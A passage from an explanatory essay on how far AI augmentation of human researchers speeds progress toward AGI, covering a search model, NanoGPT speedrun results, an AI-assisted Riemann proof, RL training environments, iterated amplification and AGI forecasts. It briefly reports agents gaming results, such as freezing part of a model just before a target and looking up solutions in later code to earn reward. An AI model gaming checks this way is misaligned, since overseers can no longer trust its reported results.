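where *h* and *a* are the search efforts of people and agents, each equal to the money spent times how fast that money finds apples. Agents appear only in the first term, so no amount of spending on them touches the high apples.

Suppose, for example, that agents can reach 60% of the improvements and search five times as fast per dollar as people, and that people working alone would find 63% of all the improvements with $1 million. The table shows the share of improvements still undiscovered at different budgets.

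| Budget | Agents alone | People alone | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 57% | 78% | 57% |
| $500,000 | 45% | 61% | 43% |
| $1 million | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| $2 million | 40% | 14% | 10% |

The best policy is to spend about the first $358,000 on agents and the rest on people. People add nothing on a budget of $250,000, but with $2 million they find 30% of all the improvements, on top of what agents could find alone. A short, cheap test could therefore suggest that people have become unnecessary even though they would still contribute to a long project.

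The model also explains why running an agent twice does not double the gain, since the second run searches branches the first has already picked. Each new generation of agents should bring a burst of improvements, after which the work returns to humans. Cunningham and Shetty guess, very loosely, that the agents of March 2026 could advance a well-studied algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck.

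In an experiment by Karpathy, an agent spent about two days trying around 700 changes to the code that trains a small language model. It found about 20 that worked together and cut training time by roughly 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements when tuning the code by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

The model has no term for AI that makes people faster, so it describes a division of labour and leaves out much of what augmentation usually means. It also assumes that the high apples stay out of reach until a better agent arrives. In practice, a person's discovery can open up improvements for agents to find, which would make people and agents more valuable to each other than the table suggests.

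### The NanoGPT record

The NanoGPT speedrun publicly documents who found which improvements. Between May 2024 and March 2026, its participants set 77 records and cut the time to train the model from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Four of those records are credited jointly to a person and an AI system. Cunningham and Shetty describe the AI contributions as shallow. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library and saved about 1.2% of the training time. By contrast, Muon, a new training method from human research on the speedrun, cut the time by 21%, and developers later used it in much larger models.

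METR sorted the records by how much insight they needed. The easier ones, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a setting, together made training about 21 times faster, and the deeper ones made it about 1.5 times faster again. People made nearly all the easy improvements, so most of the past gain came from human work that agents might now be able to do. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since most recent human records were not deep either.

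In July, METR gave agents more time and money than in earlier tests, with budgets of up to $10,000 each, and started them from record 78. When METR rechecked the results, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. METR roughly estimates that each 1% takes $2,500 of human labour, so people could have achieved the same speedups for $2,500 to $4,000. The agents may have wasted much of their budget on unnecessary experiments, so better management could make them cheaper. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's. Some of the rest came from tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

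Agents did better on another track of the contest, where entrants try to use fewer training steps and can mostly change only the method that adjusts the model as it learns. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the AI company Prime Intellect left agents to work on this track for two weeks in May. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. In a later test by Prime Intellect, the best agent, Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps after almost nine days, but the human record was 2,600.

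Agents passed the human record, people moved well ahead again, and stronger agents then closed most of the gap. This is roughly what the apple-picking model predicts. It would be even better evidence for an augmentation stage if the people who set the new record had used AI, as many programmers now would, because the contest would then have shown people with AI beating AI alone.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

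In mathematics, a person's share of the work can shrink as a project progresses. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found the proof with Claude. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

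The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it, but nobody had to. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's community reports that it certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Checking by people, which slows down much AI-assisted work, hardly limited this project.

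Mathematicians had known for more than 160 years that the question was worth answering, and Lean could check whether an answer was right. AI research seldom has these advantages. In this case, the main thing left for a person to contribute was the choice of approach, and Alpöge contributed at least some of it. One success cannot show whether Claude alone would have found the same approach, or another that worked. Mathematicians could find out by giving Claude a large set of open problems, adding an expert's opening suggestions to a random half of them, and comparing the number of proofs in each half.

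## Training data, supervision and revenue

Most of the people who could help bring AGI nearer will never do AI research. Some teach models their own professions, some judge answers that no computer can grade, and far more buy AI tools, which pays for chips. AI can help all of these people, but its help does not always affect how soon AGI arrives.

### From an expert's knowledge to a training task

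Suppose a developer wants a model to handle customer support for a computer parts shop, and a customer reports a faulty monitor. In an interview, an experienced support worker might explain that they first look up the order, then search for troubleshooting articles on that exact product. When GPT-5.2 faced such a request, it searched for general articles on monitors and missed the right one, even though the worker's method sounds too obvious to mention.

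The request was a task at Corecraft, a fictional retailer that the data company Surge AI built for testing and training models. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment in which the model practises, a simulated version of the shop's computer systems. The environment has more than 2,500 records of things such as customers, orders and products, and 23 tools for searching or changing them. It also includes some of the mess of a real business, such as searches that stop at ten results without warning that there are more.

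Experts then write the tasks, each with a rubric, a list of specific things that a good answer must contain. One criterion at Corecraft is that the reply should point out that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card. A second AI model checks the answer against the rubric, and

reward = criteria met / criteria in the rubric

The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times (16 at Corecraft) and training makes the better attempts more likely. If the attempts met 5 criteria out of 10 on average, training would reinforce the steps in an attempt that met 8 and discourage those in an attempt that met 3. If all 16 had the same score, the model would learn nothing from them. Partial credit helps avoid this. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that fully passes a task 5% of the time would score zero on all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

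After training once on each of 1,000 tasks, the open-weight model GLM 4.6 passed 37% of new Corecraft tasks, up from 25%. It had to meet every criterion for a task to pass.

AI already helps with much of this work. It graded 16,000 attempts at Corecraft, far more than the experts could have read. It can also attempt a draft task dozens of times to show how hard the task is. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the business for Epoch AI, report that developers often want a success rate of at least 2% or 3% before training starts. AI can also write the simulated websites, though one laboratory researcher complained that most of these are too buggy to use.

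Experts can also rely on AI too much. One interviewee wondered how a company can tell that its contractors aren't using language models. If a contractor lets a model write the rubric, the rubric may leave out what the model doesn't know. Graders need careful checking in any case, because models find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, such as looking up the solution in a later version of the code.

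*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which an AI researches the question and writes the rubric in place of an expert. Small models trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples with such rubrics outperformed all the baselines, including on tests of expert reasoning. The method should work best where there is good published evidence, since web research won't reveal details such as how one particular shop treats late returns.

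### What laboratories spend on experts

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, although a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. The computing power for training on a task can cost more than the task itself. The start-up Mechanize estimates this computing cost at about $2,400 per task.

Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. An investor's estimate, Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expects laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic's spending started at $50 million and grew fivefold, it would reach only $250 million.

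The firmest figures for 2026 come from Mercor, a supplier that recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to train and test models. A Chinese news article, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), relays a report by The Information that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million. About 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be about $410 million in six months. These figures cover all of Mercor's expert work, including rating models' answers, and not just work on environments.

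Even so, experts cost laboratories much less than chips do. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026.

### Whether the training carries over

Training a model in a simulated shop brings AGI closer only if the model also gets better at other work. After such training, GLM 4.6 improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks of tool use and customer service.

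Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on six outside coding benchmarks, though the 20-point gain came from solving five of 20 tasks instead of one. Training seems to have taught the model to finish work it mostly had the knowledge to do already. Before training, its typical failed attempt on one benchmark passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. It would leave out a requirement or test only the cases its code was written to handle.

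In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks, none involving software engineering, and its score on a software benchmark rose by 5.8 points.

All three experiments come from Surge AI, which sells this kind of data. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found a much larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar work. They trained small models in one of five simple environments and tested them in the other four. One model gained 65 points in the simulated household where it trained, but only 3 points on average elsewhere. Training the same model in a grid world cut its web shop score from 29 to 10. Across all their experiments, the average change outside the training environment ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of nearly 7. Surge AI's 5.8-point gain falls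 within that range, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest.

Some environments probably teach more general skills than others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training carried over better from environments that had more information to take in and required more complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what the model saw also helped, which is some evidence that realistic clutter like Corecraft's is useful.

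If none of the training carried over between occupations, laboratories would need separate tasks for each one. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, though Foody is Mercor's chief executive and has an interest in a high count. At the usual prices, 1,000 tasks for each occupation would cost $160 million to $1.6 billion, which a leading laboratory could afford. Quality is a harder problem than cost. After training on a thousand tasks, GLM 4.6 still failed most of the work in a single job, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said it was hard to maintain standards while producing more tasks.

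Augmentation is helpful but not necessary for producing training data. Laboratories pay for what experts know, and AI makes it cheaper to turn that knowledge into thousands of graded attempts. They could buy the same knowledge from experts who work without AI, but they would get fewer tasks for their money.

### Iterated amplification

An expert can write a rubric only for work they know how to judge. A city choosing between two designs for a transit system might wait ten years to find out how well its choice worked. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train models on such questions. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the same answers on its own.

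Suppose the model can answer only simple factual questions so far. In the first round, the person takes a question slightly too hard for it, such as what a tram line would cost to build. They ask one copy of the model to list similar projects, other copies to give the cost of each project, and another to explain how the new line differs. The person combines the replies into an estimate. After many such questions, the model trains on the original questions and the final answers, and learns to estimate a construction cost in one step.

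In the second round, the person asks which of the two transit designs is better. Copies of the improved model estimate the costs, forecast the number of passengers and look for risks, each in a single step. The person decides how much each consideration matters and picks a design. The model then trains on many such decisions until it can compare designs without help.

The second round takes the person about as much work as the first, but its answers draw on many more simple ones. If every question breaks into ten smaller ones, a first-round answer draws on ten simple answers and a second-round answer draws on 100. The model also learns the person's values, because the verdicts reflect how much the person cares about cost compared with, say, reliability.

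For quality to rise, the person and the copies together must do better than one copy alone. They don't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues say that ten copies which together do 10% better than one would still be useful. But the model also has to retain most of the improvement when it trains on the answers. If quality were a single number, each round would multiply it by

(1 + gain from teamwork) × (1 − loss in training)

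As with the wider feedback loop, the product has to be above 1 for quality to improve. If each round brought a 10% gain and a 5% loss, quality would be 55% higher after ten rounds. With a 12% loss instead, it would be 28% lower.

Mistakes in the copies' answers can add to the loss. If a verdict depends on five answers and each is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. The person therefore has to notice when an answer looks wrong. The method also fails on problems that nobody can break into useful parts.

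In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program broke up the questions instead of a person. The questions were puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, whereas the other models needed tens of millions of correct answers. These results suggest that the process can be stable, but the experiments did not test whether people can break up real problems well enough.

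### People checking AI with AI's help

Later experiments have tested whether a person and an AI together can judge answers better than the AI alone, though without training a new model on the results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. The raters were recruited online and were not selected for fact-checking skill.

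The researchers then let people decide only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. If people judged the same 280 sentences in both cases, this evidence raised their accuracy on them to about 85%, even though the AI alone had judged those sentences less accurately than people had.

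People relied on the AI too much when they could see its verdict, its explanation and how confident it was. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in giving useful help to judges who know that an AI is usually but not always right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove that the critique pulled the ratings together, but if it did, the ratings were closer to one opinion than to four independent ones.

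The evidence also stopped helping Jain and colleagues' raters as they improved with practice, and some of the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. In iterated amplification the model would be improving too, so each round would require finding new places where people could still correct it.

Iterated amplification depends on augmentation, because the model learns what counts as a good answer only from the person's choices. AGI would need augmentation only if some essential skill could be taught no other way. A laboratory may not need iterated amplification where the world supplies a reward, as in Silver and Sutton's plan for learning from experience. The person's role can also shrink within iterated amplification, since Christiano and colleagues' design includes a second model that learns to imitate the person and produces the training answers instead.

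### Sales, chips and better models

As Altman described, revenue from AI can pay for the computing power behind the next model. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026.

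This acceleration doesn't necessarily mean the products were improving faster. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so their combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

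Chip factories can't keep up with growth like that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chip supply grows about 3.3-fold a year. When revenue grows much faster, companies bid up the price of computing power. Todd reports that this price used to fall about 30% a year, but then rose 30% in four months. One company can use its revenue to outbid its rivals, but the industry as a whole has to wait for more chips.

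How much this loop matters for AGI depends on how much of AI's progress comes from computing power. Growth rates give a rough answer. If training compute grows as fast as the supply of chips, its share of the growth in effective compute is

log(3.3) / (log(3.3) + log(yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency))

The result depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the last column also credits computing power with half of algorithmic progress, as Cotra's calculation does.

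| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Share from training compute | Share with experiments included |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 52% | 76% |
| 3.5-fold | 49% | 74% |
| 10-fold | 34% | 67% |

So computing power directly explains between a third and a half of progress, and perhaps two thirds to three quarters if experiments are counted too. These shares are approximate, since customers use many of the same chips and training compute may not grow at exactly the same rate as supply, but they are large enough for revenue to matter a great deal. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop from sales to training compute can raise capability even if nobody finds a better algorithm, though they expect economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

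The loop works just as well whether customers use AI to help their workers or to replace them. Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, and that this makes the staff better at their jobs. If another company spent the same amount on AI and dismissed half its staff, the developer would earn the same revenue and could buy the same chips. Developers might even earn more from replacement. In Todd's example, an hour-long coding task costs about 30 cents with AI and $30 with a person, which leaves a lot of room to raise the price of AI.

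Augmentation therefore matters to the revenue loop only at the start. A model that can't yet do anyone's job alone can still sell as an assistant, so its developer earns money for the next model sooner.

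## How close experts think current AI is to AGI

Prominent researchers disagree about how close current AI is to AGI, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they define AGI differently. Some think AGI has already arrived, in which case nobody needs to augment researchers to reach it. Others think it is two or three years away, which would give augmented researchers only that long to make a difference. Still others think current AI lacks some essential ability. If they are right, AGI may have to wait for an idea that only people can supply.

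### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues, four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, made this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They define AGI informally as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then consider increasingly demanding evidence, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California.

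The least demanding level of performance is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real person. The second level is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is a revolutionary scientific breakthrough. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the first two levels but not the third, which hardly any human reaches either.

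They also reject several requirements that others impose. They think an intelligent system can make mistakes, lack a body and act only when asked, like the Oracle of Delphi.

Several commenters on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were unconvinced that it is. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. A table with a suitable reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Maudlin's point is that, in principle, the way a system produces its answers is relevant evidence of whether it is intelligent.

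People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is a large part of why psychologists speak of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using this research. A medal in mathematics is good evidence that a teenager could also learn to run a shop, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could, because an AI may be brilliant at mathematics and remember nothing from one day to the next. Since each test of an AI reveals less about its other abilities, there is good reason to demand more evidence from AI than from humans, a practice Chen and colleagues complain about.

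When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, also said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's definition of AGI is stricter than the one in *Nature* because it requires autonomy and better-than-human performance at most economically valuable work.

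If Chen and colleagues are right, augmentation did little to bring about AGI, because the models they describe came out before there was much evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. But their kind of AGI may still need people to give it problems and choose its goals, so a period like the augmentation stage could follow AGI and precede something more capable.

### The case that AGI is near

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, brought his AGI forecast forward during 2026. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he expected AGI around 2030, possibly 2029, and was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That would mean late 2028 or 2029.

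Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he says in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, distinguishes two levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while "full AGI" can also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. In an interview summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026, he provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg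 gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Legg may be less optimistic than Hassabis, though he sounds more so. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and full AGI still takes another three to six years, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis expects something similar by 2029.

Neither thinks AGI is here yet. In September, Legg said it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The new institute, which both men help to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to its launch essay, current systems fail at some basic tasks, but "we expect those gaps to be closed soon".

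In an interview quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and consistency as gaps. He later told Kantrowitz at Davos that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). A model that learned continually would keep gaining skills after its release, as an employee does in a new job. Hassabis is therefore forecasting that researchers will solve these problems soon, which is a stronger claim than saying larger models will be enough.

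On this view, the augmentation stage may have only two or three years left. That could still matter, because at twice the ordinary pace, two and a half years would bring five years' worth of progress. However, Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, so Hassabis may expect AGI by 2029 even without much help from augmentation.

Others think AI will soon go well beyond AGI. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence would arrive soon and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He wants technology that gives everyone more agency, which is close to the co-improvement that two Meta researchers recommended in 2025.

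### The case that something essential is missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers large language models a dead end. He left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up, AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A world model predicts how a situation will develop, including what would happen if an agent took a particular action. An agent with a good one can simulate a plan before carrying it out.

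Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen under different circumstances, and language models can often do this. The two sides have different abilities in mind. A language model can say that a glass pushed off a table will probably break, but a robot clearing the table has to predict how far this particular glass will slide. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* that, after the Riemann proof, LeCun joked that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny kind of superintelligence. His opponents could accept this and still call the AI intelligent, because they treat physical skills as separate from intelligence.

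Richard Sutton thinks the part missing from current AI is learning from experience, as he and David Silver propose. He is harder to classify than LeCun because he and Silver also think today's technology is a sufficient foundation for that kind of learning.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, thinks current AI lacks generality. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* comment, he argues that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, so high scores can come from increasingly good approximations of intelligence.

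LeCun has also questioned whether AGI is a sensible goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, doubt that humans are truly general. They would prefer AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and that can also fill gaps in what people can do. This standard measures how well a system learns, regardless of what it can do at the start.

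Experts agree more about what current AI lacks than it appears from the public argument. Hassabis wants continual learning, Sutton wants agents that learn throughout their lives, and LeCun and his co-authors want AI that adapts to new tasks. They differ mainly on whether developers can add this ability to current systems or need to start from a different kind.

### Scoring models against human abilities

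*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, uses a scoring system that shows some of these gaps. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental skills. The system covers ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each is worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100% means AGI.

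| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that rate, a model would reach 100% in early 2029, close to Hassabis's forecast. But all of the gain came from seven abilities, while speed and the two kinds of long-term memory did not improve. If those three stayed where they were, no model could score more than 77%.

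GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics on this scale, so AI's mathematical results in 2026 could not have raised its score. A model that remembered last week's conversations, however, could gain up to 10 points.

The total also depends on how one combines the ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that cannot retain new information across sessions can be generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Equal weights allow other strengths to make up for GPT-5's zero for storing memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that penalizes such imbalances. One simple way to do this is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which gives GPT-5 a total of zero. If it scored even 1 out of 10 for storing memories, its ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 58%, but its multiplied total would rise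 from zero to about 49%. Neither method is obviously correct. The ordinary total is a better guide to how many abilities a model has, and the multiplied total to whether a single weakness could undermine the rest.

The same machine could count as AGI under some of these definitions but not others. A hypothetical model released in 2028 that equalled a well-educated adult at every cognitive task, but had never produced an original scientific idea, would score 100% on the scale and meet Legg's minimal standard. It would not meet his full standard or Hassabis's, nor OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people. Chen and colleagues would say that AGI had arrived at least two years earlier.

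### What surveys and past forecasts show

The survey that sceptics cite most often was published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

This is weaker evidence that AGI is distant than it sounds. The question was whether scaling would be enough, and someone could answer no and still expect researchers to find the missing methods within three years. Hassabis, who lists unsolved problems and expects AGI by 2029, could have answered no. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. A respondent thinking of larger models trained on more text might not have included agents that practise long tasks through reinforcement learning.

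The respondents also answered before GPT-5, before METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and before AI outperformed experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal. The Riemann proof came twenty months after the report. None of this shows that scaling is enough, but some respondents would probably answer differently now.

More recently, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared old forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated progress by the widest margin, as did superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had also underestimated progress in his own forecasts.

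If the same correction applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, between late 2028 and late 2035. The correction may not apply, because it comes from errors on much shorter forecasts and AGI is harder to define than most of what people predicted. Still, the record is a reason neither to dismiss company leaders' dates as hype nor to accept them unchanged.

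The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters even more. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Yudkowsky argues that AI's earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named this one in advance. Forecasters who were wrong about mathematics could still be right that AI lacks memory or a usable model of the physical world.

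### Whether people must supply the missing ideas

If LeCun or Marcus is right that current AI lacks something AGI requires, that would imply a need for people only if current AI could not find the missing part itself. It might be unable to because it may only recombine what people have already done. It might also need the missing ability before it could discover it, but that seems doubtful, since people designed aircraft without being able to fly, and a model without long-term memory might help invent a form of it.

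Mathematics is a good test of the claim about recombination because many of its open problems had resisted every attempt to solve them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI helped to produce the Riemann proof, separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty and solve a series of conjectures in combinatorics. Whether or not it was recombining existing work, AI was useful on problems whose answers were not in any textbook.

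These successes still involved people. Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months. He believes current AI could not have done it alone, and argues that real AGI would not have needed the guidance. VentureBeat also reports that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

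It is less clear how much of the thinking people must do. Some of the combinatorial results came from a 16-year-old running an AI pipeline on her laptop. She may be very talented, but she had not spent decades in the field, so choosing a good target and building a good process may be enough for some problems. Marcus also noted that the Riemann proof was 250,000 pages long and had taught no general lessons about how to do mathematics. That objection weakened somewhat within days. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes checks of a version with 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original 17 million.

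On balance, the evidence from mathematics weakens the claim that AI can only rearrange familiar material, but leaves open whether it can choose a new direction for a whole field. Hassabis's 1911 test is meant to measure that ability. Even in that test, the system could check its answer against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known since 1859 to drift in a way Newton's theory could not explain.

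AI's ability to find the missing parts of AGI may therefore depend on whether anyone can test for them. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that one "can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Continual learning looks testable, since a laboratory could teach a model a new procedure and check days later whether it had retained both the procedure and its older skills. Generality in Marcus's sense is much harder to test, because developers can train a model for any fixed set of tests.

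People may still have to supply the idea, in which case AI could at least help them try more ideas. If each attempt has the same chance of success,

expected time = (time to think of an idea + time to test it) / chance that the idea works

Suppose an idea takes a researcher two weeks to think of and eight weeks to build and test, and one in 200 works. Finding one that works takes 2,000 weeks on average. If AI cut the eight weeks to one, the search would take 600 weeks, and even instant building and testing would leave 400. If better suggestions from AI also doubled the chance of success, the 600 weeks would fall to 300.

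This arithmetic holds only if people are trying roughly the right kind of idea. If no idea of that kind can work, faster testing only helps them give up sooner. That is useful, but some ideas look poor in small experiments and succeed only with much more computing power, so a quick test could also lead people to abandon the right one.

Faster engineering could even delay the discovery. AI assistants have been trained on much more code for language models than for unfamiliar designs. Suppose trying an idea takes ten weeks, eight of them for testing, and the assistants cut testing to one week for a variation on a language model but only to six for something like LeCun's world models. Trying an unfamiliar idea would then take eight weeks, so each researcher could try 25% more of them. But a variation on a language model would take only three weeks, and many researchers would probably prefer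 the quicker results, a temptation Licklider had noticed in his own choice of problems. If more than a fifth of the people exploring unfamiliar designs switched, the search among those designs would slow down.

A version of Hassabis's test would show more directly whether AI can come up with the ideas itself. Researchers could train a model only on material from before 2017, give it computing power for experiments, and see whether it invents something like the Transformer. If it did so without help, the argument that AGI needs people for their ideas would be much weaker. If it failed, giving it hints might show how much help it needed, although the person giving them would already know the answer.
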